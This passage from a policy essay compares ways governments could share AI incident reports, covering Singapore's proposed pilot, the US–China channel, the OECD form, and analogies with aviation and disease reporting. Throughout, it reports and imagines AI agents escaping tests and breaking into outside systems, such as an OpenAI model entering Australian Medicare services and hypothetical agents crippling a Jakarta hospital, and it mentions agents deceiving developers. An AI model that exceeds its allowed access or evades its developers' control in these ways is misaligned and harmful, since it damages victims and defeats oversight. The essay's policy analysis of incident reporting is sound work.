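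Removing names from reports would protect AI developers less than it protects pilots, because there are thousands of pilots and only a few frontier developers. Even without names, a report that an agent had broken into a large host of AI models would identify the developer and the host. A safe harbour also disadvantages victims, especially foreign ones, who may have no evidence except the developer's records. It should therefore protect the report but not the underlying logs.

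The last objection is that reports could teach attackers. OpenAI's models got out through a previously unknown software flaw, and a description of it would have helped criminals until someone fixed it. The usual solution is to report a flaw privately and publish the details after it is fixed. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law, and the emergency office accepts them confidentially. Several developers already exchange some of this information with each other. The Future of Life Institute (2025) describes an agreement among companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, though how they use the agreement is unclear.

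Confidentiality answers the security objection well, but it also decides who is left out.

### What a foreign government could learn

Ziosi observes that many governments will want reports when a model causes serious harm within their borders. Current rules provide for little such reporting.

Suppose again that an agent escapes from a test in California and shuts down a hospital's computers in Jakarta, without injuring any patients. The developer would have to report this to California only if the agent had also deceived it in the way SB 53 describes. If a patient died because the developer had lost control of the agent, the developer would have to report that within fifteen days. But the officials who received the report could share it only with the governor, the legislature, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, and not with Indonesia, according to the text of the law published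 by Counsel Stack. The federal government could choose to tell Indonesia, but SB 53 does not require it to.

Indonesia could also read the yearly summary that California's emergency office must produce from 2027. The office must combine the reports and remove names, so the hospital would be hard to recognise. If officials keep interpreting the threshold as they did for Hugging Face, the summary may contain very little.

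The EU might well know more. If the developer had signed the code of practice and treated the shutdown as a serious cybersecurity breach, it would report to the AI Office within five days of discovering its own role, and the report would identify the victim. Article 78(5) of the AI Act allows the Commission and member states to share confidential information with regulators outside the EU, but only under an agreement that protects it. Without one, EU officials could have a detailed account of an attack on an Indonesian hospital and be unable to share it with Indonesia's regulators.

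The hospital's government may hear of the incident soonest from the hospital itself. The federal guidance recommends that developers coordinate with affected parties and set up channels for outsiders to report incidents. A developer that followed it would call the hospital, which could then tell its own government. OpenAI made no such call to the German programmers' site, according to the host. The practice is voluntary, and even a willing developer may fail to reach the victim, as Anthropic did in one of its three cases.

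## Sharing AI incident reports between governments

Under the European and American laws, a developer reports to a regulator, and an affected government elsewhere may never see the report. In October 2026 Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed that governments exchange incident reports.

### Singapore's proposed pilot

Wong made the proposal on 28 October at a virtual meeting of leaders from 22 countries and the European Commission, hosted by Finland and Norway. Singapore had argued for something similar on 24 September, when Tan Kiat How, a senior minister of state, told a forum that countries could agree on incident reporting without regulating AI in the same way (Lee, 2026, *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting*).

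The pilot would have four steps, as AsiaOne and EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026) describe it:

1. Interested countries and other parties join voluntarily.
2. They agree on a common set of incident categories and on what information to share about each incident.
3. They work out how to collect and exchange this information securely, while respecting legitimate security and commercial concerns.
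4. They test the arrangement and identify practical difficulties before considering a wider framework.

Wong wants the pilot to include near misses and reports from the businesses and governments that use AI. These users run into serious failures that no existing rule requires anyone to report.

Suppose an AI agent at a Singapore bank tries to send a customer's money to the wrong account and a clerk stops it. The bank loses nothing and may assume that it set the agent up badly. A Finnish hospital and a Norwegian shipping company that had similar trouble with agents running on the same model might also blame their own setup. If all three reports reached the pilot under the same category, they would suggest a fault in the model.

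Most frontier developers are in the United States and China, and neither country signed the September declaration behind this meeting. Users' reports also partly get around this problem, because a Singapore bank can tell its own government about an American model without the US government's consent. But users can see what a model did and rarely why, and they can't see a developer's internal tests. For example, Hugging Face could have reported its intruder to such a pilot in July, but it could not have named OpenAI.

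Wong sensibly wants participants to agree first on what information they will share. ASEAN's leaders did not do this before approving their haze monitoring system in 2013. Participants would still have to check that their secrecy laws allow them to share the information.

They would also have to decide what the reports are for, which *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) lists as an unsettled question. A government can warn others with little more than the model's name and a description of the failure, but the warning has to go out within hours. Investigators looking for the cause need detailed logs, which may take weeks to collect. According to research the paper cites, collecting incident information does not reduce risk by itself. Somebody has to analyse it, and Wong's outline leaves open who would.

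Finland and Norway announced that experts from interested countries would continue the discussions. They gave no timetable and did not say that anyone had accepted the pilot. Wong suggested that small groups of countries from different regions could lead on particular tasks, so Singapore could begin with a few partners.

### Asking the developers directly

Two weeks before Wong's speech, several governments, alarmed by an incident in Australia, had asked AI companies to report incidents faster. In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model had entered non-public parts of the Australian government's Medicare statistics service. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. The public did not learn of the breach until September.

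K. Shanmugam, Singapore's coordinating minister for national security, met company representatives and ministers from other countries during Singapore International Cyber Week. On 13 October he announced that Singapore and other countries had asked for full and immediate transparency, according to *S’pore asks AI firms for full transparency after Australian government hack* (Chee, 2026). *Govt seeking co-operation with frontier AI firms on transparency and early warning* (AsiaOne, 2026) adds that they wanted help with future threats. *Singapore International Cyber Week* (Ng, 2026) reports that the governments made the requests to Anthropic and OpenAI privately.

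Shanmugam described the companies' response as "an attitude of cooperation", according to CNA's *Singapore asks major tech firms for full transparency, quicker information-sharing* (2026). It is hard to hold companies to an attitude. If they had promised to notify the affected government within, say, 72 hours of discovering an intrusion, outsiders could later have judged whether they kept that promise.

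The next day Anthropic opened an office in Singapore and signed a memorandum with the government. The company agreed to technical exchanges on evaluating its models for safety and security (Koh, 2026, *Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate AI models for safety*). Officials who know how a model behaves in tests will understand an incident report better, but they still need the company to send one.

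Private meetings also favour governments that developers want to please. Singapore hosts a large cybersecurity conference and several AI companies' regional offices, while Laos has neither. A regular arrangement would reach more countries. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) suggests adapting Information Sharing and Analysis Centers, through which companies in one industry pool warnings about attacks. It ranks better information sharing second in importance among its priorities.

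### A common form from the OECD

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, published a common framework for reporting AI incidents in February 2025. It is essentially a form with 29 criteria, including the harm, the people affected and the task the AI system was doing. A government can adopt the form and keep its own laws on who must report.

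Governments need a common reporting form because their definitions of an AI incident differ so much. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) cites the OECD's finding of significant variation. The Hugging Face breach was reportable under the EU's code of practice and fits the US federal definition of a control incident, but Californian officials decided that it did not meet their threshold. If the three authorities exchanged only their official lists of incidents, the breach would not appear on all of them.

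The same paper describes a useful rule from European financial regulation, under which related incidents are counted together if they share a root cause. The rule suits AI well because thousands of organisations use the same model, so a hundred trivial failures, each in a different office, could count as one serious incident.

The OECD's form is voluntary. According to dig.watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026), Mathias Cormann, the OECD's secretary-general, argued at a meeting in New Delhi in February 2026 that incident reporting was among the most important safety infrastructure to build. He also argued that the OECD's reporting framework could develop into an international centre for responding to AI incidents. Dig.watch's summary of the session lists the centre's legal authority among the unresolved issues.

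Wong has urged governments to build on existing efforts, and using the OECD form would save the pilot months of drafting. But no ASEAN state belonged to the OECD when it published the framework, so some governments may regard it as an outside standard. A clerk with an urgent problem will also not fill in 29 fields. The pilot could start with a notice of five or six fields and collect the rest later.

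### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China agreed to a channel for AI incidents when their presidents met in Washington in September 2026. The White House announced the channel on 25 September, along with a regular dialogue on AI. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements. They are almost identical, except that the American one uses the term "super intelligence" for the technology.

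Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that neither the United States nor China explained which incidents the channel was for or what each would tell the other. On 10 November the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described the channel as a direct way for the two countries to alert each other to serious incidents. He also expected them to share methods for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later there was still no public information about who would staff the channel, what would count as serious or what a government should do after receiving an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

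These gaps could be dangerous. Without shared criteria, one country could mistake a technical accident for an attack, Christopher LaRoche warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, as cited by EconoTimes. Suppose an American AI agent escaped from a test and got into a Chinese power company's systems. A call from Washington within the hour might prevent retaliation, but only if Chinese officials believed it. They would be more likely to believe it if earlier calls about smaller incidents had turned out to be true.

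Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Bessent's announcement afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. That would reduce the risk of automatic retaliation, though an official can also misread an alert.

A channel for sharing AI incident reports between governments may not last. American and Chinese officials held a first dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but it did not continue after the change of administration in Washington, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. A channel run by permanent agencies, with written procedures, would be more likely to last.

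The channel connects the governments of the two countries where most frontier developers are, but neither has promised to pass alerts on to Southeast Asian governments or anyone else.

| Arrangement | Who would tell whom | What they would report | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's pilot | Participating governments tell one another | Serious failures and near misses, including users' reports | Proposed on 28 October 2026, with no timetable |
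| OECD framework | Anyone who adopts the form | AI incidents, under 29 criteria | Available since February 2025 |
| US–China channel | Each government tells the other | "Serious" incidents, with no public definition | Agreed in September 2026, with no public procedures by 17 November |
| Cyber week requests | Developers tell governments | Attacks and breaches that involve AI | Companies receptive, with no public deadline |

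### How states investigate air accidents

Wong models the pilot on aviation, where states have shared findings about accidents for decades. Under Annex 13 to the 1944 Convention on International Civil Aviation, the state where an aircraft crashes must investigate. It notifies the states where the aircraft was registered, operated, designed and built, and each of them may send a representative with access to the evidence. Those states must also supply relevant information on request. The investigators' only purpose is to prevent accidents, and the annex separates their work from assigning blame or liability. They should publish a final report, if possible within a year. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* notes that the annex also requires no-blame investigations of some near misses.

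Indonesia accepts these rules, although it has described its neighbours' concern about haze as interference. In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX belonging to the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. Indonesian investigators led the inquiry, and American investigators and Boeing, the aircraft's American manufacturer, took part. The final report, published a year later, found that software on the aircraft had repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor, and it also criticised the airline's maintenance. After an AI incident abroad, no government has access to the developer comparable to Indonesia's access to Boeing.

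American regulators warned pilots about the problem within days of the Lion Air accident but let the aircraft keep flying, and another 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 157 people. A warning helps only if somebody with authority over the product acts on it. For AI, that is usually the developer or its home government.

Governments can disagree about what caused an accident even when the investigation isn't meant to assign blame. In December 1997 a jet belonging to SilkAir, a Singaporean airline, crashed into a river in Sumatra with 104 people on board. Indonesia's investigators said they could not determine the cause. The American investigators, who took part because Boeing built the aircraft, thought the evidence pointed to deliberate action by a pilot. Both views became public, which is probably the best that states can do when they disagree and neither can overrule the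 other.

Governments that guard their sovereignty accept foreign investigators after air accidents because almost every country has an airline that flies abroad and citizens who fly on foreign ones, so any state may be the source of an accident one year and its victim the next. Frontier AI is much more lopsided. The United States would be the source state in most incidents involving its developers' agents, and it would gain less from rules that gave foreigners access to evidence. The US–China channel is easier to explain, because each country has developers that could harm the other.

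*Beyond Training* (2026) recommends that AI governance copy aviation's separation of three roles. Airlines operate aircraft, regulators license them, and independent bodies investigate accidents. Without this separation, the paper argues, operators tend to suppress reports or regulators politicise them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes how NASA collects American pilots' confidential reports on behalf of the aviation regulator. This arrangement follows the same idea, since pilots do not have to confess to the agency that issues licences. Singapore's pilot programme could similarly place its reports with a body that neither regulates AI companies nor competes for their investment, which would rule out most digital ministries.

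### How states report disease outbreaks

Aviation may be too optimistic a comparison, because a state rarely loses much by announcing a crash that everyone can see. A government that reports a disease outbreak may lose tourists and export markets within days, long before it knows how bad the outbreak is. A country or company with a hidden AI failure is in a position closer to that government's.

The International Health Regulations of 2005 bind almost every country. Officials assess an unusual event by asking whether its effects on public health are serious, whether it is unexpected, whether it could spread abroad, and whether it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If at least two answers are yes, the government must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of its assessment. A few diseases, such as smallpox, always require notification.

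Governments wrote the 2005 International Health Regulations after SARS, a severe respiratory disease that spread through southern China from November 2002. Chinese authorities did not report it to the WHO until February 2003, when rumours were already circulating abroad. Under the regulations, the WHO may act on unofficial sources, including news reports, and ask the government concerned to verify them. The government must give a first reply within 24 hours. If it refuses to cooperate and the risk is serious enough, the WHO may tell other states what it knows.

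This duty is much firmer than the haze treaty's requirement to "respond promptly", because it sets a deadline for answering and attaches a consequence to refusal. But it doesn't let the WHO enter a country without permission, so states that value non-interference have been able to accept it.

The regulations are weaker at protecting states that report honestly. Under them, governments should avoid unnecessary restrictions on travel and trade and justify any that significantly disrupt traffic, but the WHO cannot penalise those that don't. In November 2021 South African scientists identified the Omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus and announced it promptly. Within days many countries had banned flights from southern Africa. South Africa's government complained that they were punishing it for good science, and the bans may make other governments slower to report dangerous variants.

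Indonesia raised a different grievance around the start of 2007, when it stopped sending samples of the H5N1 bird flu virus to the WHO's network of laboratories. Its health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, objected that foreign companies could use the samples to make vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. The dispute led to a 2011 agreement under which countries share flu viruses with pandemic potential and manufacturers set aside some vaccines and other supplies in return. Governments in Jakarta or Vientiane that send AI incident reports could reasonably want something back too, such as early access to fixes or help with an investigation, because they would otherwise be giving American companies free test results.

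### When disclosure pays

A simple calculation helps to compare these cases. It is only an illustration, and nobody has measured the numbers. Suppose a company or government knows about an incident that others may not have noticed. Let *D* be the cost of disclosing it, in lost business, lawsuits and embarrassment. Let *p* be the chance that others will discover it anyway, and *S* the added penalty for having concealed it. Someone who discloses pays *D*. Someone who conceals pays *D* + *S* if caught and nothing otherwise, so the expected cost of concealment is *p*(*D* + *S*). A purely self-interested actor therefore discloses if

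*D* < *p*(*D* + *S*).

In the table, costs are in millions of dollars.

| Case | *D* | *p* | *S* | Expected cost of concealment | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible plantation fire | 10 | 0.95 | 2 | 11.4 | Disclose |
| Hidden AI failure | 10 | 0.10 | 2 | 1.2 | Conceal |
| The same failure under better rules | 4 | 0.30 | 10 | 4.2 | Disclose, narrowly |

The fire and the hidden AI failure differ only in the chance of discovery. A satellite will probably detect the fire, so the plantation company saves almost nothing by not reporting it, while the AI developer can expect to save $8.8 million by not reporting the failure.

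If a government relied on penalties alone, with a one-in-ten chance of discovery and a disclosure cost of $10 million, *S* would have to exceed $90 million, far above California's maximum of $1 million per violation. Several smaller changes together can achieve the same result. In the last row, legal protection for early reports lowers *D*, regular checks of developers' logs raise *p*, and *S* rises only to $10 million.

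If *S* is zero, the right side of the condition is *pD*, which is less than *D* unless discovery is certain. So a self-interested actor that faces no added penalty never does better by disclosing, even when discovery is very likely. The haze treaty and the health regulations both lack fines, so lost trust is the main penalty for concealment. Delay can also let an outbreak or a fire spread, and the extra damage to the state itself counts towards *S*.

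In aviation, lowering *D* is the main way to encourage people to report near misses, which outsiders seldom discover. The health regulations mostly raise *p*, by letting the WHO use unofficial sources. South Africa's experience shows how other governments can raise *D* again.

The condition leaves out other possible reasons to disclose. Anthropic published its three break-ins although neither of the two victims it reached had noticed anything, so the chance of discovery was probably low. Perhaps it feared leaks from its own staff, valued a reputation for candour, or thought disclosure was right. The condition also applies only if the actor knows what happened. A developer that never checks its logs knows of nothing to conceal, and a higher penalty for concealment could encourage it not to look. Rules that punish concealment therefore also need to require developers to search for incidents.

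Users' reports have an advantage here because the user who reports a faulty model is not the company that the news hurts most. The Singapore bank's *D* is mainly the embarrassment of having trusted the agent, plus the risk of annoying its supplier. Governments could lower *D* further by keeping the bank's name confidential and by refusing to enforce contract terms that forbid customers from reporting failures.

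### Exchange without interference

ASEAN governments would probably accept an exchange that made no finding of fault. A report would describe what the model did and how to prevent a repeat, without judging whether a government had supervised the developer properly. Indonesia has worked under such rules in aviation for decades. However, victims would get no ruling to support a claim for compensation, and careless developers would be treated the same as careful ones. No-fault wording would reassure few companies if a participating government could use the reports in court. Indonesia's reluctance to share concession maps probably owed something to Singapore's Haze Act, under which prosecutors could use a map to help convict a company. Participating governments would have to promise not to prosecute on the basis of a report, though they could still gather other evidence.

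**Pooled data** is also fairly easy to accept, because no government would have to accuse another. Each would send its reports to a common host, which would publish totals and patterns, much as the regional weather centre publishes hotspot counts. But totals would not help the hospital in Jakarta, whose government needs to know which agent got in and whom to call. Warnings would also come late, since a pattern appears only after several organisations have suffered the same failure. The host could reduce both problems by naming the model involved in each report but not the organisation that reported it, which other users seldom need to know. In urgent cases, a government could still contact the affected state directly.

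Voluntary entry is the hardest choice to evaluate. It lets a pilot start without waiting for reluctant states, whereas the haze centre has had to wait, and no government can complain that others forced it to open its files. However, the states and companies with the most to hide are the least likely to join. Wong's pilot could run smoothly for a year among countries with few frontier developers and yield little information about the incidents that developers discover themselves. To encourage others to join, members could reserve the detailed reports for those who contribute. They would have to count a report of "no incidents" as a contribution, or poorer states with little AI in use would lose access to the warnings they need.

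Governments can join voluntarily and still take on firm duties as members. A member could promise to acknowledge another member's question within 24 hours and to answer it or give reasons for refusing within, say, two weeks. It would keep the right to refuse or to leave. The deadlines would keep some governments out, so the pilot would begin with fewer members. But an exchange without deadlines could repeat a problem with the haze treaty, under which Indonesia could refuse a question about a single hotspot without clearly breaking a rule.
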